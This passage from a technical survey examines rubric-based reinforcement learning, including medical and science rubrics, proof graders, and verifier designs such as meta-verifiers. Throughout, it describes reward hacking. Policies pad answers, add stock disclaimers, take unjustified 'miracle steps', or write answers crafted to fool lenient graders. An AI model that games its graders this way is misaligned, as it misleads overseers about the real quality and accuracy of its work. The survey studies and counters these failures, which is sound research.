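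A stronger grader reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one, and even the better science policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts by what the grader must check. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight, and about half of all the weight went to criteria that require one specific statement. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or of some unwanted feature, held 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Listing the facts that should appear in an answer is much easier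 than listing everything that could be wrong with it.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet these by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

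The longer answers also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers with that prompt's average over training. Without this step, hard prompts would hide the relation between rubric scores and errors, because they have both low scores and many errors. When an answer met more presence-based criteria than usual, it tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but its error rate was no higher (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims, and factual precision would not reflect the added mistakes.

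This evidence is correlational. Length, claims and rubric scores all rose together during training, and nobody varied the share of presence-based criteria to see whether the answers changed. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so a second run could give somewhat different numbers. Giving the absence-based criteria more weight and training again would be a direct test. (Other researchers have already tried altering the rubrics: *Rubric Dropout* hides some criteria at random during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them beforehand.)

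The same policy declined less on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Among the 718 prompts where both kinds of judging produced a clear majority, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 407. The effect may be smaller because answers to HealthBench questions became only 1.7 times as long, instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues link it to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where presence-based criteria hold 76.1% of the weight. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on them and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

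### Are judges without the rubric a better standard?

The judges in the second comparison used a general scoring guide, without a list of facts for each prompt, and this guide favours short answers. Conciseness is one of its five qualities, and padding also lowers the score for relevance. The score for factual correctness depends on the number of errors: one or two earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. An answer three times as long with the same error rate will therefore usually get a lower mark. Judges are also instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

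Much of the trained policy's defeat may therefore come from the guide. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a judge with a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while another rises, since the bias only shifts the curve by a constant. That holds if the judge adds the same amount to every answer, but a judge that penalizes length will give lower scores as a policy's answers get longer, even if its standards never change.

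The penalty for length is still reasonable. Someone with a burn may well prefer the shorter answer, and five mistakes can do more harm than two, however many correct statements surround them. The judges' overall preference depends on how heavily they weigh these concerns.

Model judges also don't reliably predict what experts prefer overall. In Goel and colleagues' study, the panel of models agreed only modestly with the experts, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone matched the experts' majority on 50% of research plans, no better than chance. In the CHERRL experiments, the self-praising policy trained on instruction prompts scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although its IFBench score had fallen by 8 points. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that judges that compare whole answers favour the hacked style. Such judges also tend to favour their own writing, and *Self-Preference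 Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether rubric graders do the same. This bias shouldn't have affected the Scale AI comparison, in which both answers came from versions of Qwen.

Studies with human judges give mixed evidence on whether rubrics work better than overall judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, and comparing pairs of answers worked better than scoring them with a rubric and took less than half the time. But overall preferences vary from person to person. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians choosing between medical answers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.47), and their choices matched those of the original users in only 60% to 64% of cases. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that raters reproduced scores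 more reliably on narrow, case-specific criteria than on several broad ones, such as how clearly a doctor explained things. But a rubric that is scored reliably can still omit something important.

Judges without the rubric are best used as a second measurement, because the policy hasn't trained on their verdicts and they can detect faults the rubric leaves out. They aren't clearly more accurate than judges with the rubric, so when the two disagree as sharply as they did here, people who know the subject should read the answers.

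Goel and colleagues had experts compare plans, and the experts preferred those from the trained policy. Its reward penalized long plans, while the Scale AI reward had no length penalty. Physicians could compare the Scale AI answers in the same way, without knowing which model wrote each one. Another run with a word limit would then show how much of the damage comes from length alone.

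## Experiments that repair or vary the rubric

In the Scale AI runs, graders credited criteria that answers hadn't met. Separately, the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. A rubric can also become outdated during training. Once every answer in a GRPO group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects the update, and the rubric doesn't penalize faults that have only recently appeared in the policy's answers.

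Here is a made-up medical rubric for the kitchen burn, with five presence-based items of equal weight:

- Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes
- Names signs that call for a doctor
- Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing
- Mentions the usual healing time
- Names a suitable painkiller

A padded answer passes all five items and scores 1.0, although it recommends toothpaste and lists twenty rare complications. It also says vaguely to cool the burn "for a while", which a lenient grader accepts. A plain answer has none of these faults but scores 0.8 because it omits the healing time. Training therefore favours the padded answer. Each remedy below changes these two scores differently.

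### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric as written. At each training step, a program hides a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It hides the same criteria for every answer in a group so their scores remain comparable.

With two of the five items hidden, the padded answer still scores 3/3 = 1. The plain answer also scores 1 on the 40% of steps where the healing time is hidden, so the two answers tie on those steps. On the rest it scores 2/3. Its average is still 0.8, so dropout doesn't reduce the padded answer's average lead.

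The general calculation works the same way. Let d be an answer's verdict on a criterion minus the group's average verdict, w the criterion's weight, and f the probability of hiding each criterion. The answer's lead over the group then has

mean (1 − f) × Σ(w × d) and variance f(1 − f) × Σ(w × d)².

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the factor 1 − f has no effect and only the noise matters. With f = 0.5 and weights of 1, the variance is 0.16 for an answer that leads by 0.8 on one criterion and 0.04 for an answer that leads by 0.2 on each of four criteria. Training should therefore reinforce a single trick less steadily than a broad improvement. But the noise is just as large for an answer whose one advantage is naming the danger signs. *Rubric Dropout* presents the calculation as motivation, not as a proven explanation.

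The experiments trained Qwen3 models with *RubricHub* rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used rubrics unlike those in training to grade the models' answers to test prompts. The medical prompts came from HealthBench-Hard and the science prompts from ResearchQA.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The science score fell by 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in that run every science answer reached the length limit, so some of the fall may come from truncated answers. The table gives the peak score from Claude and, for steps 400 to 600, the average score from Claude and the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

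| Criteria hidden | Medicine: peak / late / false credit | Science: peak / late / false credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% / 28.2% / 40.4% | 67.5% / 50.4% / 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9% / 29.2% / 38.9% | 69.4% / 56.8% / 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% / 30.1% / 37.2% | 69.8% / 57.4% / 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decay much more than it raises the peak. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science score fell by 16.4 points after its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would work better than letting the dropout run continue, but finding that checkpoint requires a second judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap.

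The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. The largest, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2% with half the criteria hidden and 23.2% with none hidden. A second run with half the criteria hidden scored only 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it comes from one run per setting.

Hiding one criterion does little if another rewards nearly the same thing. If a program hides each of two duplicates with probability 0.5, it hides both only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. Late in training, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and both subjects. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two 4-billion-parameter runs with ordinary dropout, and the stronger run scored higher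 than block dropout.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't correct a badly written criterion. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a medical rubric on the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, and one item requires each of two other names for the injury to appear at least twice. Training that hides this item half the time still rewards the repetition, but less regularly.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such weaknesses before training begins. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and names the flaw. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the capital. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and serious. Another model then rewrites the rubric.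 The change is kept only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the repair is justified. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three without an accepted change.

In the burn example, an attacker might write an answer that recommends toothpaste, and the repair might add the item "Recommends no harmful home remedy". The padded answer and the plain one would then both score 5/6 ≈ 0.83. A second repair, such as fixing the loosely graded cooling item, would put the plain answer ahead.

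According to Yang and colleagues, *Chasing the Tail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, refines a rubric by comparing varied answers that are all good. This is meant for when most answers pass the obvious criteria and only finer differences separate the best. If only one of two strong answers to the burn question advises taking off rings before the finger swells, that advice becomes a new rubric item. The padded answer's score drops to 0.83 if it lacks this advice. The comparison does not discourage the toothpaste advice unless one of the strong answers contains it.

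Yang and colleagues compared the methods on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics written in one attempt gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of cases, those from *Chasing the Tail* in 74.0%, and the attacked and repaired ones in 77.1%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote passing answers without trying to make them bad. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain doesn't come from longer rubrics. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts at the problems themselves, because several sets cover mathematics and reasoning, and each criterion has to state the facts needed to apply it.

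They then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 requests from real chatbot users. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Rubrics | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Written in one attempt | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 31.9 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| Attacked and repaired | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

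The HealthBench-Hard scores are averaged differently from those in the dropout experiments. Adjusting for length and style makes it less likely that the repaired rubrics did better by encouraging longer or more heavily formatted answers. But three passes through 2,000 requests in batches of 128 come to only about 47 updates. In the medical run without dropout, the decline began around step 240, so the runs with repaired rubrics may have ended long before the policy could exploit the rubrics' remaining weaknesses.

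### Writing new criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from the policy's actual answers, whereas an attacker has to guess what the policy will do. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the starting model or the previous version of the policy. o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. This leaves about eight criteria, which the method adds to the human-written ones for that update.

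In the paper's example, the only criterion in a rubric on detecting carbon dioxide is whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and another adds an unneeded remark about solubility, but both get full marks. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that distinguishes them. This criterion serves the same purpose as the relevance terms in factual rewards, but the reason behind it is specific to the prompt.

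Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound. If g is the average direction of the update and the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, then

‖g(true) − g(rubric)‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ|w(missing)|.

The bound on the update's error grows with the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding them tightens the bound. The proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so a mistaken new criterion would introduce an error that the bound doesn't cover.

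One criterion this process produced is that the answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". Adding that criterion and one about safe treatment to the burn rubric would give the padded answer a score of 5/7 ≈ 0.71 and the plain one 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts:

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
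|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus a fixed general requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus new ones from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus new ones from pairs, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus new ones from pairs, previous version as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval is more than 8 points, but only 2.4 to 3.5 after adjusting for length. The fixed requirement, which comes from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, does nearly as well on the adjusted measure and needs no second model during training. Pairs have a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard. In a separate run on expert science prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% with human-written rubrics to 38.1% with the previous version as control, a difference of only about four of the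 test's 198 questions.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, also remove criteria that no longer help distinguish between answers. Their policy, based on Qwen3-8B, searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from search results, and these stay in use throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers and the material it found, then proposes more criteria. Positive criteria reward useful knowledge that appears in an answer but not in the rubric. Negative criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. After scoring, a program discards any added criteria on which all the answers got the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked.

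The score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights, so meeting a criterion with a negative weight lowers the score. If we added "Pads the answer with irrelevant complications" to the burn rubric with a weight of −1, the padded answer would score (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, the same as the plain one.

During reinforcement learning, the model's average on four benchmarks of long answers rose from 53.9 to 65.6, and its HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8. This stage also rewarded searching, citing and correct formatting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the criteria.

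Keeping the criteria that best separate the current answers could also make training less effective. *Rubric Dropout* includes a run with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Late in training, its medical score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary weights, perhaps because answers differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit. The difference is small for a single run, and POW3R doesn't write new criteria that could expose this exploitation.

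### Letting a program check what it can

None of these methods makes the grader more accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* addresses grader error in tasks that combine images and text. If a criterion concerns a value such as a number, a time or a position in an image, a language model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. A model judge handles the remaining criteria, which made up about 39% of the criteria used to train the grader.

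In the burn example, the extractor would find no duration in "for a while", so the padded answer would fail the cooling item and score 0.8, though the toothpaste would still not lower the score. If the cooling item were essential, the method's rule for essential criteria would reduce the reward to 0.

To test the grader, the researchers built 1,000 bad answers and measured how often it gave undeserved credit:

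| Bad answers | Program and hidden values | No program | Program, values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three versions, so testing only those answers would not have revealed the difference. The program helped only when the correct values were hidden from the extractor. Even then, answers written to fool the grader got undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that a program checked. A program can compare two values correctly and still give the wrong result if the extractor gives it a value that the answer never stated.

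A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than when it was trained with a reward for the final answer alone. That gain reflects the whole method, including its extra criteria. The program's own contribution is unknown because no run used the same rubric with only a model judge.

### Comparing the tests

| Remedy | Main problem addressed | Compared with | Final grading |
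|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Exploiting fixed criteria and a lenient grader | Same rubric, nothing hidden | Claude, with other rubrics |
| Yang and colleagues | Missing or loose criteria | Other ways to write rubrics | GPT-4.1 |
| *Chasing the Tail*, as tested by Yang and colleagues | Criteria too coarse for the best answers | Other ways to write rubrics | GPT-4.1 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Missing and stale criteria | Same rubric, nothing added | Model judges and some answer keys |
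| Shao and colleagues | Missing and stale criteria | Model before reinforcement learning | Model judges, with human-written or human-checked rubrics |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* | Grader error | Reward for the final answer | Mostly answer keys |

The gains can't be ranked because the starting models, prompts and comparisons differ. The judges also vary in how independent they are of the training. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the training grader and GPT-4.1 as the final judge, and two models from one family may share preferences. The dropout experiments used a judge from another developer and tracked its scores throughout training, so they are the best test here of whether a gain lasts.

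Yang and colleagues say that repairing the rubric beforehand complements dropout. The burn example supports this, since dropout alone does not penalize the toothpaste. Testing the combination would require training on repaired rubrics for at least 600 steps, both with and without dropout, and having a stronger judge grade the answers every 20 steps.

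## Training on graded mathematical proofs

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a correct answer can come from unsound reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and would receive full marks if only the answer were graded. Many other problems ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. To train a model on proofs, developers need a grader that checks the argument.

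### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraction as an example of a coincidence that an answer-only reward can't detect. Mang and colleagues studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with such a reward. In one problem, the model must find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks this pair only for n = 1 and concludes that no other solution exists. Mang and colleagues call such an unexplained leap to the right result a miracle step.

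Annotators counted 131 flaws of six kinds in solutions with correct answers. The most common kind, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 flaws were miracle steps.

Mang and colleagues then had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorized many answers from its original training data, though the evidence is only a correlation. A reward for the final answer reinforces a memorized answer as strongly as a derived one.

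Grading each step is an older idea, and a grader that does this is called a process reward model. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step of school-level word problems. Both led to similar numbers of correct answers, but correct reasoning required step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) applied step-level grading to harder competition problems. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this work as an extension of earlier verifiers, which scored complete solutions.

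### Why one broken step ruins a proof

An all-or-nothing reward suits proofs because each step usually depends on earlier ones, and the conclusion depends on them all. A proof with 19 valid steps and one invalid step doesn't establish its theorem. The exceptions are errors in side remarks and slips that a reader can easily repair. An all-or-nothing reward is harsh on a biography with one wrong date, because the biography's other facts are still true.

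Competition markers give partial credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, reproduces a 7-point marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In the problem, P is a polynomial with n distinct nonzero roots. For some fixed k below n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root. The reference proof assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

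Here is the scheme applied to an invented proof that does everything well except the last part:

| Milestone | Points | The flawed proof | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 | 1 | Justifies the reduction | 1 |
| Show that two divisors of P have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 | Counts the positions correctly | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 | Does the algebra correctly | 2 |
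| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 | Gives x³ − 1 as an example | 0 |

The proof gets 5 out of 7, a reward of about 0.71. The scheme gives no credit for examples alone, and it caps the score at 5 if the last part is flawed. But the last part supplies the contradiction, so without it the proof does not establish whether P has a nonreal root.

Partial credit can help early in training because it separates a nearly correct proof from a worthless one even when no attempt is complete. Later, it can reward a policy that never completes a proof more than one that often does. A policy that always scores 5 out of 7 averages 0.71, while one that solves the problem completely 60% of the time and otherwise scores zero averages 0.60.

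### How far graders agree with experts

Ma and colleagues tested graders without training a prover. Three models wrote 435 proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts marked them from 0 to 7. This dataset is called ProofBench. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The table gives the average distance between each model's marks and the experts', in points:

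| Grader | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Graders that saw only the problem were generally too generous. With no other guidance, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Providing the marking scheme helped much more than providing the reference solution, perhaps partly because the experts used the same scheme. o3 agreed less with the experts when Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme.

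The paper's best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 marks and is off by 0.93 points on average. When it was used to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices averaged 4.14 points. The best available proofs averaged 4.62, and the choices of a grader that only marked proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. ProofGrader can therefore rank a fixed set of proofs, but it may be less reliable on proofs from a policy in training.

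*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for 7-point marks over yes-or-no verdicts on the same selection test. It averaged 32 judgements per proof, which turns even yes-or-no verdicts into a fine scale, and this may explain the difference. The test also had only 29 problems, so one problem changes the result by more than 3 percentage points.

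Their more worrying finding is that graders can do well without understanding any mathematics. On a different set of proofs, they tried a rule that predicts "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle". For all other problems, it predicts "correct" if the proof contains three hyphens in a row and "incorrect" if it doesn't. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens. A grader trained on these proofs could learn to reward hyphens, and a policy trained with that grader could easily learn to add them.

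Mahdavi and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge. With their main prompt, training raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted proofs that were correct) from 22.9% to 54.0%, but an untrained copy with a stricter prompt reached 57.6%. On problems with known final answers, training barely changed precision (60.4% before and 62.6% after) and cut the share of correct solutions the judge accepted from 67% to 17%. The judge had become stricter without becoming much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognize signs of a careless style, such as missing justifications.

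Even a grader that is usually right can be a poor source of reward on hard problems. GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs, written by a weaker model, for two difficult olympiad problems and accepted seven of them, or 15%. If a policy solved such a problem in 2% of 1,000 attempts, a grader that accepted flawed proofs at that rate and every valid proof would accept 20 valid proofs and 147 flawed ones, so training would mostly reinforce mistakes. Newer models probably accept fewer flawed proofs, but the same arithmetic applies whenever training uses problems the policy can rarely solve.

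### Training against miracle steps

Mang and colleagues trained a separate grader with 4 billion parameters to penalize unjustified leaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six kinds of flaw, and scored sample solutions from 0 to 10. The grader learned to reproduce these scores. Its F1 at detecting flawed solutions with correct answers was 0.693, compared with 0.381 for an existing process reward model. However, 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were flawed.

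They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, once with a reward for the final answer and once with the rubric score. The published "before and after" figures compare these two models. Gemini counted these flaws in their solutions:

| Flaw | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
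| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but harmless errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to the longer, more detailed solutions that the rubric reward produced.

On AIME 2024, a competition with numerical answers, a problem counted as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. By this measure, the rubric-trained model solved 62.6% of the problems and the answer-trained model 26.7%. The measure is very sensitive to lenient grading. If 100 attempts reach the right answer through bad reasoning and Gemini has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

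Gemini also wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores that the grader imitated, so it isn't an independent judge. But its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators, who found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. Final-answer accuracy, which doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement, also rose from about 58% to 84%. The rubric reward evidently improved the model's mathematics, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rubrics were necessary, because nobody trained a third model on Gemini's scores without the rubrics.

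### Checking the checker

A grader can also reject an incorrect proof for the wrong reason. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answered 54 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 48. An untrained verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its explanation endorsed the wrong answer.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this when they trained a large model to write and grade proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is

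1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its output has the right format. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero near the end. A verifier that overlooks this but invents an error near the beginning also gives 0 and earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier lists exist and justify its score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw can earn nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's scores were no more accurate than before. Better reports are still useful if the prover uses them to repair its proofs.

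#### A prover that grades itself

When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They made honest assessment part of the reward. With s as the verifier's score for the proof, s′ as the prover's own score, and m as the rating of its self-assessment, the prover earns

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

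If the self-assessment is otherwise well argued, so that m = 1, the possible rewards for good and bad proofs are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover receives some reward for a failed proof if it reports the failure. Under these assumptions, calling a proof correct gives a higher expected reward than calling it incorrect only if the verifier is more likely than not to agree. The prover receives a higher reward still if it finds and fixes the flaw before answering. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses an error, a prover that reports it receives 0.76 instead of 1.

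#### Raising the verifier with the prover

A better prover writes proofs with subtler errors, so a fixed verifier would fall behind. Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the prover's new proofs, at first with human labels. For the last two rounds, they used an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on each proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every report of a flaw several times, and a majority decides whether the report is valid.
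3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no report contains a valid flaw, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown away.

This procedure lets the evaluator improve along with the policy, which a fixed claim checker does not allow. It relies on checking a reported flaw being easier than finding one, and on at least some of the reports finding the flaw. If each report has a 5% chance of finding it, 64 independent reports will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, more reports won't help, and the procedure will label proofs with that error as correct and train the next verifier to accept them. Shao and colleagues report that their quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figures.

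#### Competition results

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on another. Experts marked these proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than a score from the model's own verifier.

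To produce these proofs, the model began with 64 attempts at each problem and 64 reports on each attempt, then revised the best attempts for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. In a one-pass test on 91 easier problems, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested, but its own verifier graded the proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a prover trained without the meta-verifier or the self-grading reward, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

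*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly uses a meta-verifier to reward a 35-billion-parameter verifier for analyses that agree with experts' findings. Its pipeline accepts a proof only if eight independent checks all accept it, and on held-out proofs it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. Mahdavi and colleagues had found that a majority vote over five checks didn't stop GPT-5 from accepting flawed proofs. Requiring unanimity could work better because one check is enough to reject a proof. If each check catches a subtle flaw 30% of the time, a majority of five catches it only 16% of the time, while at least one of eight catches it 94% of the time. However, requiring unanimity also rejects more valid proofs. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, about a third will fail at least one of the eight.

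### A small prover with a strict marking scheme

*QED-Nano* applies a simpler reward to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point grading scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. During training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, graded 16 proofs per problem, and GRPO compared their scores.

The QED-Nano team chose this grader using a measure designed for GRPO. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's average mark from its mark for each proof, did the same with the reference marks, and measured how far the results differed. Suppose experts give three proofs 1, 3 and 5 points. A lenient grader that gives 3, 5 and 7 is off by 2 points every time, but the differences between its marks are right, so GRPO would get the same training signal from it as from the experts. A grader that gives all three proofs 3 points is closer to the experts on average, but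 it provides no training signal because GRPO depends on differences between marks.

The team compared five grading prompts on 438 human-marked solutions. The best was a strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt, which tells the grader to follow the marking scheme and credit a claim only if the proof justifies it. It had an error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the ordinary version. The team then tested two models on proofs closer to those in training, using reference marks from Gemini 3 Pro rather than people. GPT-OSS-20B was off by 1.19 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 1.16, so the team chose the smaller model, which is faster. Adding a reference solution made the grader slightly worse.

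Before reinforcement learning, the policy imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. This taught it to write proofs but also to ramble, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when the proof was failing. The reinforcement learning then used short rounds in which the policy continued from a summary of its previous work. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
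|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with repeated attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
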